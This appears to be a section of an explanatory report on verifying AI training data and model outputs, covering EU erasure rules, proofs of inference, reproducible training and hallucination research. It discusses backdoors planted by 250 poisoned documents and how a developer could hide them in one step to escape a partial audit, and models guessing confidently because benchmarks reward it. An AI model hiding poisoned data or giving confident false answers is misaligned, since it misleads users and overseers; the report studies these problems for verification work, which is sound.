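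Even perfect unlearning would only produce the model the developer would have had without the document. Removing the faulty directive doesn't teach the model that the period is two years, and the model may still have learned "one year" from other websites. The developer also has to supply the correct information, though in the experiments with false capitals, training on true statements repaired the models' answers but not all of their decisions. For facts that change or get corrected, it is often more practical to have the model look up the current text when someone asks.

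### Rights to correction and erasure in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected (Article 16) and, in some circumstances, to have data about them erased (Article 17). National Law Review's *From Blocks to Rights* (2025) identifies these as the rights that conflict with a blockchain's immutability.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published draft guidance on the conflict in April 2025 and adopted the final version on 7 July 2026. *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) reject the excuse that a blockchain can't be changed, stating that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance". The EDPB first used that wording in a 2024 report on ChatGPT, so AI developers can't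 rely on the excuse either.

Suppose a lender wrongly records on a blockchain that a customer, Elena, failed to repay a loan. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) accepts that in some cases the lender can satisfy her right to rectification as an accountant would, by adding a later entry that cancels the first, even though the first stays visible. In other cases, the lender must erase the false entry, but the EDPB's guidelines don't specify which cases these are. A lender that wrote Elena's name and debt directly on the chain could be in serious trouble, because the EDPB warns that the whole blockchain may have to be deleted if the system has no provision for deletion.

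The EDPB therefore advises against putting personal data on a blockchain in readable form. If the lender needs a ledger, it should keep Elena's record in an ordinary database and put only a proof of the record's existence on the chain. A plain hash is generally not good enough, because someone could hash guesses such as "Elena did not repay" until one matched. A hash that also depends on a long secret key prevents this. To erase the record, the lender deletes both the file and the key. The string left on the chain then proves nothing and can't be connected to Elena, while the other entries remain verifiable.

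This solution permanently stores only the meaningless string, rather than the information itself. The EDPB also recommends other tools where a blockchain's strong integrity isn't necessary. It says whoever is responsible should take the "utmost care" to ensure that data are accurate before they go onto the chain, because there is so little room to intervene later.

On the same day, the EDPB issued a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). For accuracy, the draft recommends using reliable sources, timestamping the data and validating them before training. A timestamp can't validate the data, but a developer can use it to look for later corrections. If a developer copied a newspaper's article about Elena on 3 March and the newspaper corrected it on 5 March, the copy needs replacing.

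## Records of how a model was trained and what it answered

A ledger can also hold records about the model. Suppose a company runs a question-answering service and puts every exchange on a blockchain. One entry records that a user asked model X for the capital of Australia and it answered "Sydney". This record could be useful in a dispute because the company can't later pretend that its service answered "Canberra".

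In their survey of AI and blockchains, Allen and colleagues use an entry of this kind to argue that recording a model's training data and answers doesn't make the model trustworthy. The entry alone doesn't show that X produced the answer, because the company could have run a cheaper model or typed the answer by hand. Even if X did produce it, the answer is wrong, because the capital is Canberra. Another entry recording that X trained on a good encyclopedia wouldn't prove that it did.

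The survey discloses that some of its funding came from companies and foundations that support the research group IC3. One of its two editors, Ari Juels, is chief scientist at Chainlink Labs and has research support from Ripple, another blockchain company. People with these ties would gain more from the opposite conclusion, which makes their scepticism more credible. But the survey also recommends oracles for securing AI systems, and Chainlink sells oracles, so that advice deserves more caution.

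### Checking that model X gave the answer

The developer of X can sign the files that hold its parameters, just as Ana signed her sentence. This works well for models that people download and run themselves, as long as the key is safe. Signing takes very little computation compared with running the model. It doesn't help the user of a website, who receives only the answer and can't see which files produced it.

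A checker who has X could ask it the same question again. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that repeated runs gave identical results, down to the last bit, when the type of chip, software, number format and division of work among chips stayed the same. The ledger entry would need to include these details, along with any hidden instructions the company added to the question and the random numbers used to choose words.

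A busy service also processes several users' questions together, and the number in each group can slightly change the results. Software can prevent this, but *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead of one such system at about 34%. The larger obstacle is that many companies keep their parameters secret, so an outsider can't rerun the model at all.

Secure hardware, such as the enclaves Microsoft's researchers recommend for cameras, avoids this problem. The chip protects a program even from the computer's operator. It also signs a statement that ties the program's output to its code, a process called attestation. If the program also checks the hash of the parameters it loads, the statement shows that X produced the answer without revealing X. Nvidia has offered the feature on its H100 AI chips since June 2024. Allen and colleagues report that it adds less than 7% overhead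 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion.

The user has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which could secretly approve a fake device. Chips also have flaws, such as ÆPIC Leak, which let attackers extract secrets from running programs and forge attestations using only software. Physical attacks are harder to rule out, because makers of server chips gave up some protection against them in exchange for speed. These chips encrypt identical data in memory the same way, and the TEE.Fail attack exploited this by tapping the connection to the memory. The user therefore relies on the data centre to keep attackers away from the machines. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) warns that clients lose all guarantees if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one chip.

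A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in a manufacturer. The company first publishes a commitment to X's parameters, which, like a hash, fixes them without revealing them. It then runs the model and computes a short proof that the committed parameters give "Sydney" for this question. Anyone can check the proof quickly without seeing the parameters. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) points out that such a proof shows only that some hidden parameters of the declared design give this output, so the user still needs a reason to believe that those parameters are X's.

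Computing the proof is slow. The newest figures, in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), cover the main operations of several models but not a complete proof. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) gives times for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on an ordinary processor. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports times for an older system, zkLLM, on a mid-sized model.

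| Source | Model | Time to compute the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41 to 59 seconds, main operations only |
| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds, main operations only |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Small | 104 seconds for 16 tokens |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large | 526 seconds for 16 tokens |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds |

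The rows aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used different hardware and text lengths. *DiFR* (2025) repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days, at 803 seconds per token. That is probably much too high, because the model can process all the tokens of a completed answer in a single pass, and one proof could cover that pass. A proof that takes even a few minutes is still too slow for an ordinary chat, but it might be acceptable for a decision about a large loan.

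These systems also round the parameters to whole numbers to make the proof easier. The answer they prove can therefore differ from the original model's answer, unless the company also uses the rounded version for its customers.

A faster method gives up some certainty. The company commits to all the intermediate values in the model's calculation, and the checker verifies the arithmetic along one random path through them. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the check about 12. The method is good at catching a company that quietly substitutes a cheaper model. Allen and colleagues note that protecting against a company that fabricates the intermediate values is still an open problem.

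### Checking what the model trained on

The company may claim that X trained only on an encyclopedia when it also trained on 250 poisoned documents, or on something else entirely.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed an early way to test such a claim. The developer gives an auditor the training data in the order it was used, the code and a series of checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved during the run). The auditor can repeat the training between two checkpoints and compare the results, but repeating the whole run would take too much computation. For the rest, the auditor relies on models' tendency to predict a text unusually well just after training on it.

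For a text d and a checkpoint W, the memorisation score is

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen texts − loss on d,

where a lower loss means a better prediction. Suppose the developer claims that the model trained on a batch of texts between checkpoints 39 and 40. If the batch's average score rises from 0 to 0.1 over that stretch, the claim is plausible. If it rises no more than it does for unseen texts, the model probably didn't train on the batch.

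The auditor can also estimate how much of the batch the developer left out. The auditor first finds the cutoff below which 10% of the score changes for unseen texts fall. Texts that the developer skipped should behave like unseen ones, so about 10% of them should fall below the cutoff too. If only 2% of the whole batch does, the developer can have skipped at most about 20% of it, because 10% of 20% is 2%.

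A dishonest developer could also invent a training history that leads to the right parameters. It might start from parameters already close to the finished model's, or write texts whose gradients push the model in a chosen direction. Choi and colleagues therefore have the developer commit to a random seed, a number that determines both the starting parameters and the order of the data. A ledger can help by showing that the developer made this commitment before training.

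These tests add as little as 1.3% to the computing needed for the training run. But Choi and colleagues describe them as heuristics without a proof of security, and expect them to miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few documents. Srivastava and colleagues add that models may not always memorise recent data in the way the tests require. The tests could expose a developer who hid a large part of the training data, but probably not one who hid 250 documents.

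A zero-knowledge proof of the entire training run would reveal even one hidden document, because it would cover every update to the parameters. According to Liang and colleagues, the Kaizen system needs about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network from the 2010s. A recent language model with 1.6 billion parameters took 80,957 steps. Even if each of those steps also took only 15 minutes to prove, proving them one after another would take more than two years.

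Liang and colleagues avoid this burden by having the developer prove how well the finished model scores on test texts. The developer commits to the model's parameters before the auditor chooses the texts, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit the test. The paper calls this a proof of training, but it would give the same result for a model trained on stolen or poisoned data. It is more relevant to accuracy than the other proofs, since the auditor could choose questions about capital cities. The auditor would then need a correct answer key, which can be hard to produce, as the errors in Humanity's Last Exam show.

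### Repeating a training run exactly

Allen and colleagues argue that random variation in training makes it infeasible to check a model's parameters against its training record, "even in principle". Recording the seeds makes the deliberate random choices repeatable, but rounding is a harder problem. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Different chips add numbers in different orders, and after thousands of training steps the small differences produce different models.

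An earlier chapter of the same survey describes two ways engineers can remove this variation. In Srivastava and colleagues' method, the trainer calculates with extra digits and then rounds, which removes most of the differences. Two chips may still round a value in different directions if it is close to a rounding boundary, so the trainer records the direction and the auditor copies it. On three types of Nvidia chip, this method produced identical parameters for an image model with 23 million parameters and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million.

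If the auditor's result differs from the trainer's, the two can find the first step where their runs diverged by comparing checkpoint hashes, starting in the middle of the run. If those hashes match, the disagreement came later; otherwise it came earlier. Each comparison halves the number of steps left to search, so a run of 80,957 steps needs at most 17 comparisons. A judge then has to repeat only the disputed step.

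The other approach is to make every chip add numbers in the same order. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) used it in *OPEN-1B* to train a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens of text. They work for Gensyn, which is building a network of rented computers and so has a commercial interest in checking strangers' work. They published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a tool that repeats any step on an ordinary processor or graphics card. The repeated step should match the original exactly. Nobody could repeat the entire run on one home computer, so they want many volunteers to check different steps.

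Gensyn trained the model on 48 H100 chips in just under a month. Donaghy and colleagues say reproducible training is about five times slower than ordinary optimised training, but that figure excludes the time spent hashing the model at every step. With hashing, their cluster processed 169,400 tokens a second, compared with 1,136,000 for the ordinary software, so the actual run was about 6.7 times slower. They expect faster hashing to recover part of this. Because of the slowdown, they trained on a tenth as much text as a similar model from the research institute Ai2, and their model scores lower on standard tests.

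Larger developers may be able to do this with much less overhead. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its model, describes training software that gives identical results with "minimal performance overhead". *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), a paper on the same problem, also calls DeepSeek-V4's training deterministic from end to end. DeepSeek wanted to find bugs and keep its own systems consistent, while Gensyn also wanted results to match on a volunteer's laptop, which probably explains much of the difference in overhead. An outsider would also need DeepSeek's training data to check its run.

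The survey is therefore wrong that verification is impossible in principle. Most existing models still can't be verified, though, because their developers didn't train them in a way that outsiders can repeat or didn't publish everything an auditor would need.

### Why a verified run can still contain a backdoor

If volunteers repeated all 80,957 steps of Gensyn's run and every hash matched, they would know that the published data and code produced the model and that nobody added secret documents. But if the published data contained the 250 documents from the gibberish experiment, every repetition would reproduce the backdoor exactly.

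Donaghy and colleagues accept that an audit doesn't remove bias from a model, but they overstate what it can do when they write that it lets an auditor be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". Assuming roughly three words for every four tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 2,300 years to read the training data. Even reading all of it might not be enough, because the indirect poisoning described earlier trains a model to give a response that appears nowhere in the data. Having the finished parameters doesn't solve the problem either, since there is no generally effective way to detect a backdoor in them, according to Allen and colleagues.

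A partial audit can also miss secret documents. One of Gensyn's main training steps processed 4.7 million tokens, about 11 times the total in the 250 poisoned documents, so all of them would fit in a single step. An auditor who repeated 1,000 randomly chosen steps would have about a 1.2% chance of checking that one. The original experiment scattered its documents through the data, so putting them all in one step might not work as well, but a developer who wanted to hide them could try it.

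A complete audit trail is more useful once somebody has found the poisoned documents. The developer then can't deny that the model trained on them, and researchers can compare checkpoints from before and after that training to see when the behaviour appeared.

### Tracing an answer back to the training text

A user who gets the answer "Sydney" may want to know where the model learned it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from Ai2 that searches a model's training data for passages that also appear in its answer. The tool works with Ai2's OLMo models because Ai2 publishes their training data. For the largest model, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens and takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

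The search is fast because Ai2 has sorted the data in advance. In effect, the sorted list has an entry for each word in the collection, containing all the text from that word onwards. The entries are in alphabetical order, so those that begin with the same phrase are next to each other. To find the longest match for an answer that begins "Sydney is the capital", the program looks up where the answer would belong in the list. The longest match must be at the start of one of the two neighbouring entries. With 4.6 trillion entries, the program can find the place by halving the list about 42 times. It does the same from every other position in the answer at once.

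The program then discards matching phrases that lie inside longer ones and keeps the most distinctive of the rest. It measures distinctiveness by multiplying the frequencies of a phrase's tokens, so long phrases with rare words get the lowest products and count as the most distinctive. It keeps one phrase for every 20 tokens in the answer, or 23 for an average answer of 458 tokens. It retrieves up to ten documents for each phrase and ranks them by how well their vocabulary fits the question and answer.

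A search for "Sydney is the capital of Australia" could return Ana's file. It could also return an article that begins "Many people wrongly believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia". A match shows that the phrase occurs in the training data, but the user has to read the document to find out whether it makes the claim, and check another source to find out whether the claim is true.

A match also doesn't show what caused the answer. The model might have named Sydney because thousands of documents treat it as Australia's most important city, even if none of them calls it the capital. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents the tool retrieves as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. *TRAK* (2023) describes a different task, fact tracing, which is to find the training examples that cause a model to state a fact. That requires estimating how the model would change without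 a given example. Liu and colleagues consider the classical method for this, influence functions, far too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens.

Exact matching can also miss the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on program code with renamed variables. The tool did well on passages of seven tokens, but in passages longer than 15 tokens it often failed to rank the true source first, because each new name broke the match. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied the method to an OLMo model's answers to moral questions and found 86% of the matching tokens in the model's reasoning and only about 1% in its decisions. Some of that gap is expected because the decisions are much shorter than the reasoning, but the tool provided little information about where the decisions came from.

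Liu and colleagues suggest using OLMoTrace as a starting point for checking facts. When an OLMo model linked Seattle's Space Needle to the 1962 World's Fair, the tool found the same wording in the training data, and the user could open the document and see which website it came from. A tourist board's history page would be good evidence for the date, while an anonymous forum post would be much weaker, even if it contained the same words.

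## False answers from true training data

Suppose a training set has no poisoned articles, no retracted papers and no file that names Sydney as the capital of Australia, and a valid signature shows where each document came from. A model trained on these documents could still make false statements, because it can write new sentences that resemble the ones in the documents, and these can be false even if everything in the documents is true. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

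*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written by four researchers, three of them at OpenAI, explains mathematically why models trained on true data can still give false answers. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. A false document about Kalai could explain one wrong date, but three different ones look much more like guesses.

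### Writing a statement and judging one

The central theorem is about base models. Developers make a base model by pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to imitate a very large body of text. They then train it further to make an assistant.

A base model could avoid stating falsehoods by always writing "I don't know" or by copying out true training documents at random. But it would then be bad at pretraining's task, which is to give suitable probabilities to all text of the same kind as its training data, including text it hasn't seen.

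Kalai and colleagues compare writing with a simpler task, which they call Is-It-Valid. Someone mixes true statements from the training text with an equal number of plausible false ones chosen at random, and a program has to sort them. A language model can do the sorting because it gives every statement a probability. If there are |E| plausible false statements, the rule is to accept a statement as true when its probability is above 1/|E| and reject it otherwise. They prove that

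err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that a statement the model writes is false, and err_iiv is the share of the mixed statements that it sorts wrongly. |V| is the number of plausible true statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model writes statements above the threshold and how often they occur in text like the training data.

The factor of 2 comes from considering the two kinds of sorting error separately. Each false statement that the model accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the mixture, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that share. The true statements that the model rejects make up half as much of the mixture as of the training text. If δ is small, the model must write statements from below the threshold about as often as they appear in the training text. Each true statement below the threshold has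 a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of the probability below the threshold must belong to false statements.

Suppose Jonas's birthday never appeared in the training data and a base model gives each of the 365 possible dates a probability of 1/365. That is just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as false, including the right one. It is correct on all the false statements and wrong on all the true ones, so err_iiv is one half. Since δ is zero, the error rate must be at least 1 − 1/364 by the inequality, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also about 99.7%.

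The proof assumes that all the training text is true and that the number of plausible statements is finite. It doesn't depend on the model's design or on whether the model writes one word at a time. Kalai and colleagues expect real models to do worse than the theorem requires, because real training data contain errors that a model can copy. The inequality is of little use unless false statements greatly outnumber true ones and δ is small.

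### Birthdays that appear only once

Training data mention Einstein's birthday many times, but another person's may appear once, in an obituary, or not at all. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a question will be about someone whose birthday is missing from the data, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The chance that the next observation will be something new is roughly the share of past observations that were the only one of their kind. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one of their species, the next bird has about a 20% chance of belonging to a species not yet on the list.

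Now suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthdays appear only once. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of new questions drawn from the same mixture of people will be about a birthday that the model has never seen. If the model answers with a date, it will be right about once in 365 tries. Its overall error rate is therefore about

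0.20 × 364/365 ≈ 19.9%.

The mistakes are about people whose birthdays are missing from the training data. A good enough model could memorise the birthdays of all 20 million people who appear once, and the ideal model in the proof does. Those 20 million only help to estimate how many people are missing.

The full theorem allows for bad luck in the sample. With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

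where sr is the share of statements about people who appear once, |E_c| is the number of wrong dates for each person (364), and N is the number of training statements. With 100 million statements and δ at zero, this guarantees an error rate of about 18%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that would almost certainly err no more than about 20.1% of the time, so 20% is close to the best that such a model can do. With only 100,000 statements, the third term is about 33 percentage points, and the theorem guarantees nothing at all. Their introduction puts the rate at "at least 20%", which is a fair approximation only for a very large collection.

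The calculation applies to facts with no pattern, such as Jonas's birthday, which nobody can work out from other people's birthdays. Addition does have a pattern, so a model can work out the sum of two numbers it has never seen together. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends an earlier result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which didn't cover questions from a user or the answer "I don't know".

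Models also make mistakes about things they could work out. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Models read text as tokens, in this case perhaps D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as single letters, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. A better counting method would probably have helped DeepSeek-V3 more than additional true documents.

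### A model that declines to answer

The birthday result holds only for a calibrated model, one whose probabilities match how often things happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. Kalai and colleagues require a much weaker form of calibration, since δ measures the match at a single threshold.

Pretraining tends to make δ small because it rewards the model for giving high probability to the text in its data. If the model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability, it could improve its score just by scaling their probabilities down or up. Training should find such a simple improvement. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, the GPT-4 base model was well calibrated but became less so after further training.

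This also explains why a base model gives a date for Jonas's birthday instead of saying "I don't know." Documents that mention a birthday nearly always give a date, so a model that imitates them does too. If the model wrote "I don't know" whenever such a document would have given a date, it would make no errors about birthdays, but δ would be 1. The right-hand side of the inequality would then be negative, so the theorem would no longer imply any errors.

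Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable, writing that they are inevitable "only for base models". As an example of a system that never hallucinates, they describe a program that uses a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It could give the chemical symbol for gold but couldn't help with most of what people ask a chatbot, and its answers would be only as accurate as its database.

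Later work has extended the theory and looked for ways to make models abstain. *Innovation* (2026) uses the 2023 framework, in which a fact is any statement that can occur in the source of the documents. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even a true one. Ana's sentence about Sydney would count as a fact if an editor had added it. The model also counts as hallucinating if it gives any statement outside Wikipedia a nonzero probability, so proving that it hallucinates doesn't show how often it produces such statements. The 2025 paper separates true statements from false ones, which is closer to what most people mean by hallucination, but it has to assume that the training data contains nothing false.

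*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) also treats hallucination as a sorting error and proposes a system that withholds some answers. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) investigates why a model answers when it should abstain. Both approaches depend on developers wanting a model that sometimes declines to answer, and the usual tests give them little reason to want one.

### How scoring rewards a guess

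Suppose a test has 100 questions, and a model is certain of 70 answers and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it abstains on those 30, it scores 70 and makes no mistakes. If it guesses, it can expect to score 76 and make 24 mistakes. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers will rank the guesser higher. Under this scoring, even a guess with a one in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

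Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. One of the nine is Humanity's Last Exam, whose answer key had many errors. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for abstaining, but a fair answer containing falsehoods may score higher.

*Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the research, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older model is two points ahead on accuracy alone, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

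Kalai and colleagues want test makers to subtract points for mistakes and put the rule in the instructions. A model should answer only if it is more than t confident, where t is a number such as 0.9. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.9, the penalty is 9. A model with a 90% chance of being right can then expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, the same as for abstaining, so guessing pays only above 90%. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but by its own formula the penalty should be 3.)

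With a 1-point penalty for each wrong answer, gpt-5-thinking-mini would have scored −4 on SimpleQA and o4-mini −51. Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored higher, at 0. This scoring is a little unfair, because the models were not told of a penalty and might have abstained more often if they had been.

Public leaderboards do reward guessing, but Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much of the guessing this incentive causes. A company can still penalise wrong answers in its own training, so the incentive isn't the whole explanation. The difference between OpenAI's two models shows that a company can greatly reduce guessing while losing very little accuracy. Web search also reduces hallucinations, but if the search finds nothing useful, the same scoring still rewards a guess.

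### Guessing by the models of late 2026

The testing firm Artificial Analysis introduced a test with a penalty in November 2025. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three of the models it tried were more likely to give a wrong answer to a difficult question than a right one. The current version, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes, covers business, law, health, science, the humanities and software. Its "hallucination rate" is

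wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted).

This rate is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, rather than declining to answer, out of all those it couldn't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

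The rate leaves out questions the model got right, so a rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Combining the rate and the net score gives approximate results per 100 questions.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
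| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 |

Claude Opus 5.5 gave about 17 more right answers than Gemini 4 Argon, but also about 15 more wrong ones. Opus is therefore better if a wrong answer does no more harm than a right one does good. If the harm is three times the good, as it easily could be in medicine or law, Argon scores about 42 and Opus about 13.

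Calling a wrong answer a "guess" is an interpretation, because the test can't distinguish a date that a model made up from one that it learned from a mistaken document. The rate of wrong answers also excludes lucky guesses, which count as right.

Comparisons over time are also difficult. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a 15% rate for Argon on the earlier version of the test. The firm made the October version by removing questions that had become too easy. That should hardly affect the rate, since models mostly got those questions right, and GPT-6 Astra's rate only moved from 51% to 50%. Something else probably changed for Argon, perhaps the grading or the model itself.

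### Citations that don't support the answer

Many chatbots now search the web and link to their sources, which should help readers notice when an answer is a guess. In 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, tested how well this works for news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025).

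Journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the AI assistants' answers, according to *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, a summary from AIB, a broadcasters' trade association. They found serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers and major accuracy errors in 20%. The 31% covers answers whose attribution was missing, misleading or incorrect, so it is not the share of links that failed to support a claim.

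Gemini accounted for much of the sourcing problem. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that 72% of Gemini's answers had a significant sourcing fault, compared with under 25% for each of the other three assistants. If each assistant gave a quarter of the answers, those three averaged about 17%.

The assistants had improved since the BBC's first test in February 2025, when 51% of answers had significant problems. ASIS International reports 37% for the whole of the later EBU study, but that conflicts with the 45% figure and probably covers only the BBC's share of the answers. All these results are from 2025 and predate the models in the table above, so they are a poor guide to how often current assistants make such mistakes. Journalists from the broadcasters judged the answers, and broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences.

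One of the errors came from information that had once been true. ChatGPT named Pope Francis as the current Pope several months after his death, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*. A 2024 article that called Francis the Pope was accurate, and a signature and timestamp on it would still be valid. The timestamp would help by showing that the article was too old to settle who was Pope in the summer of 2025.

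A chatbot can give a false answer by misreporting a current and accurate source. Suppose a haulage company asks a chatbot how long it must keep records of its drivers' hours. The chatbot answers "one year" and links to the corrected EU directive, which requires two. The link works and the page's hash matches the official copy, but the answer is wrong. ASIS International points out that such mistakes can also damage the source's reputation, because readers may blame it for something it never published.

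Someone has to read the linked passage to catch a mistake like this, just as they would have to read any documents that a tracing tool finds in the training data. A second model could do some of this reading, since it would only have to decide whether the passage supports the answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that judging a statement is in some sense easier than writing one, so the second model could catch some of the first model's mistakes, though it would miss others.
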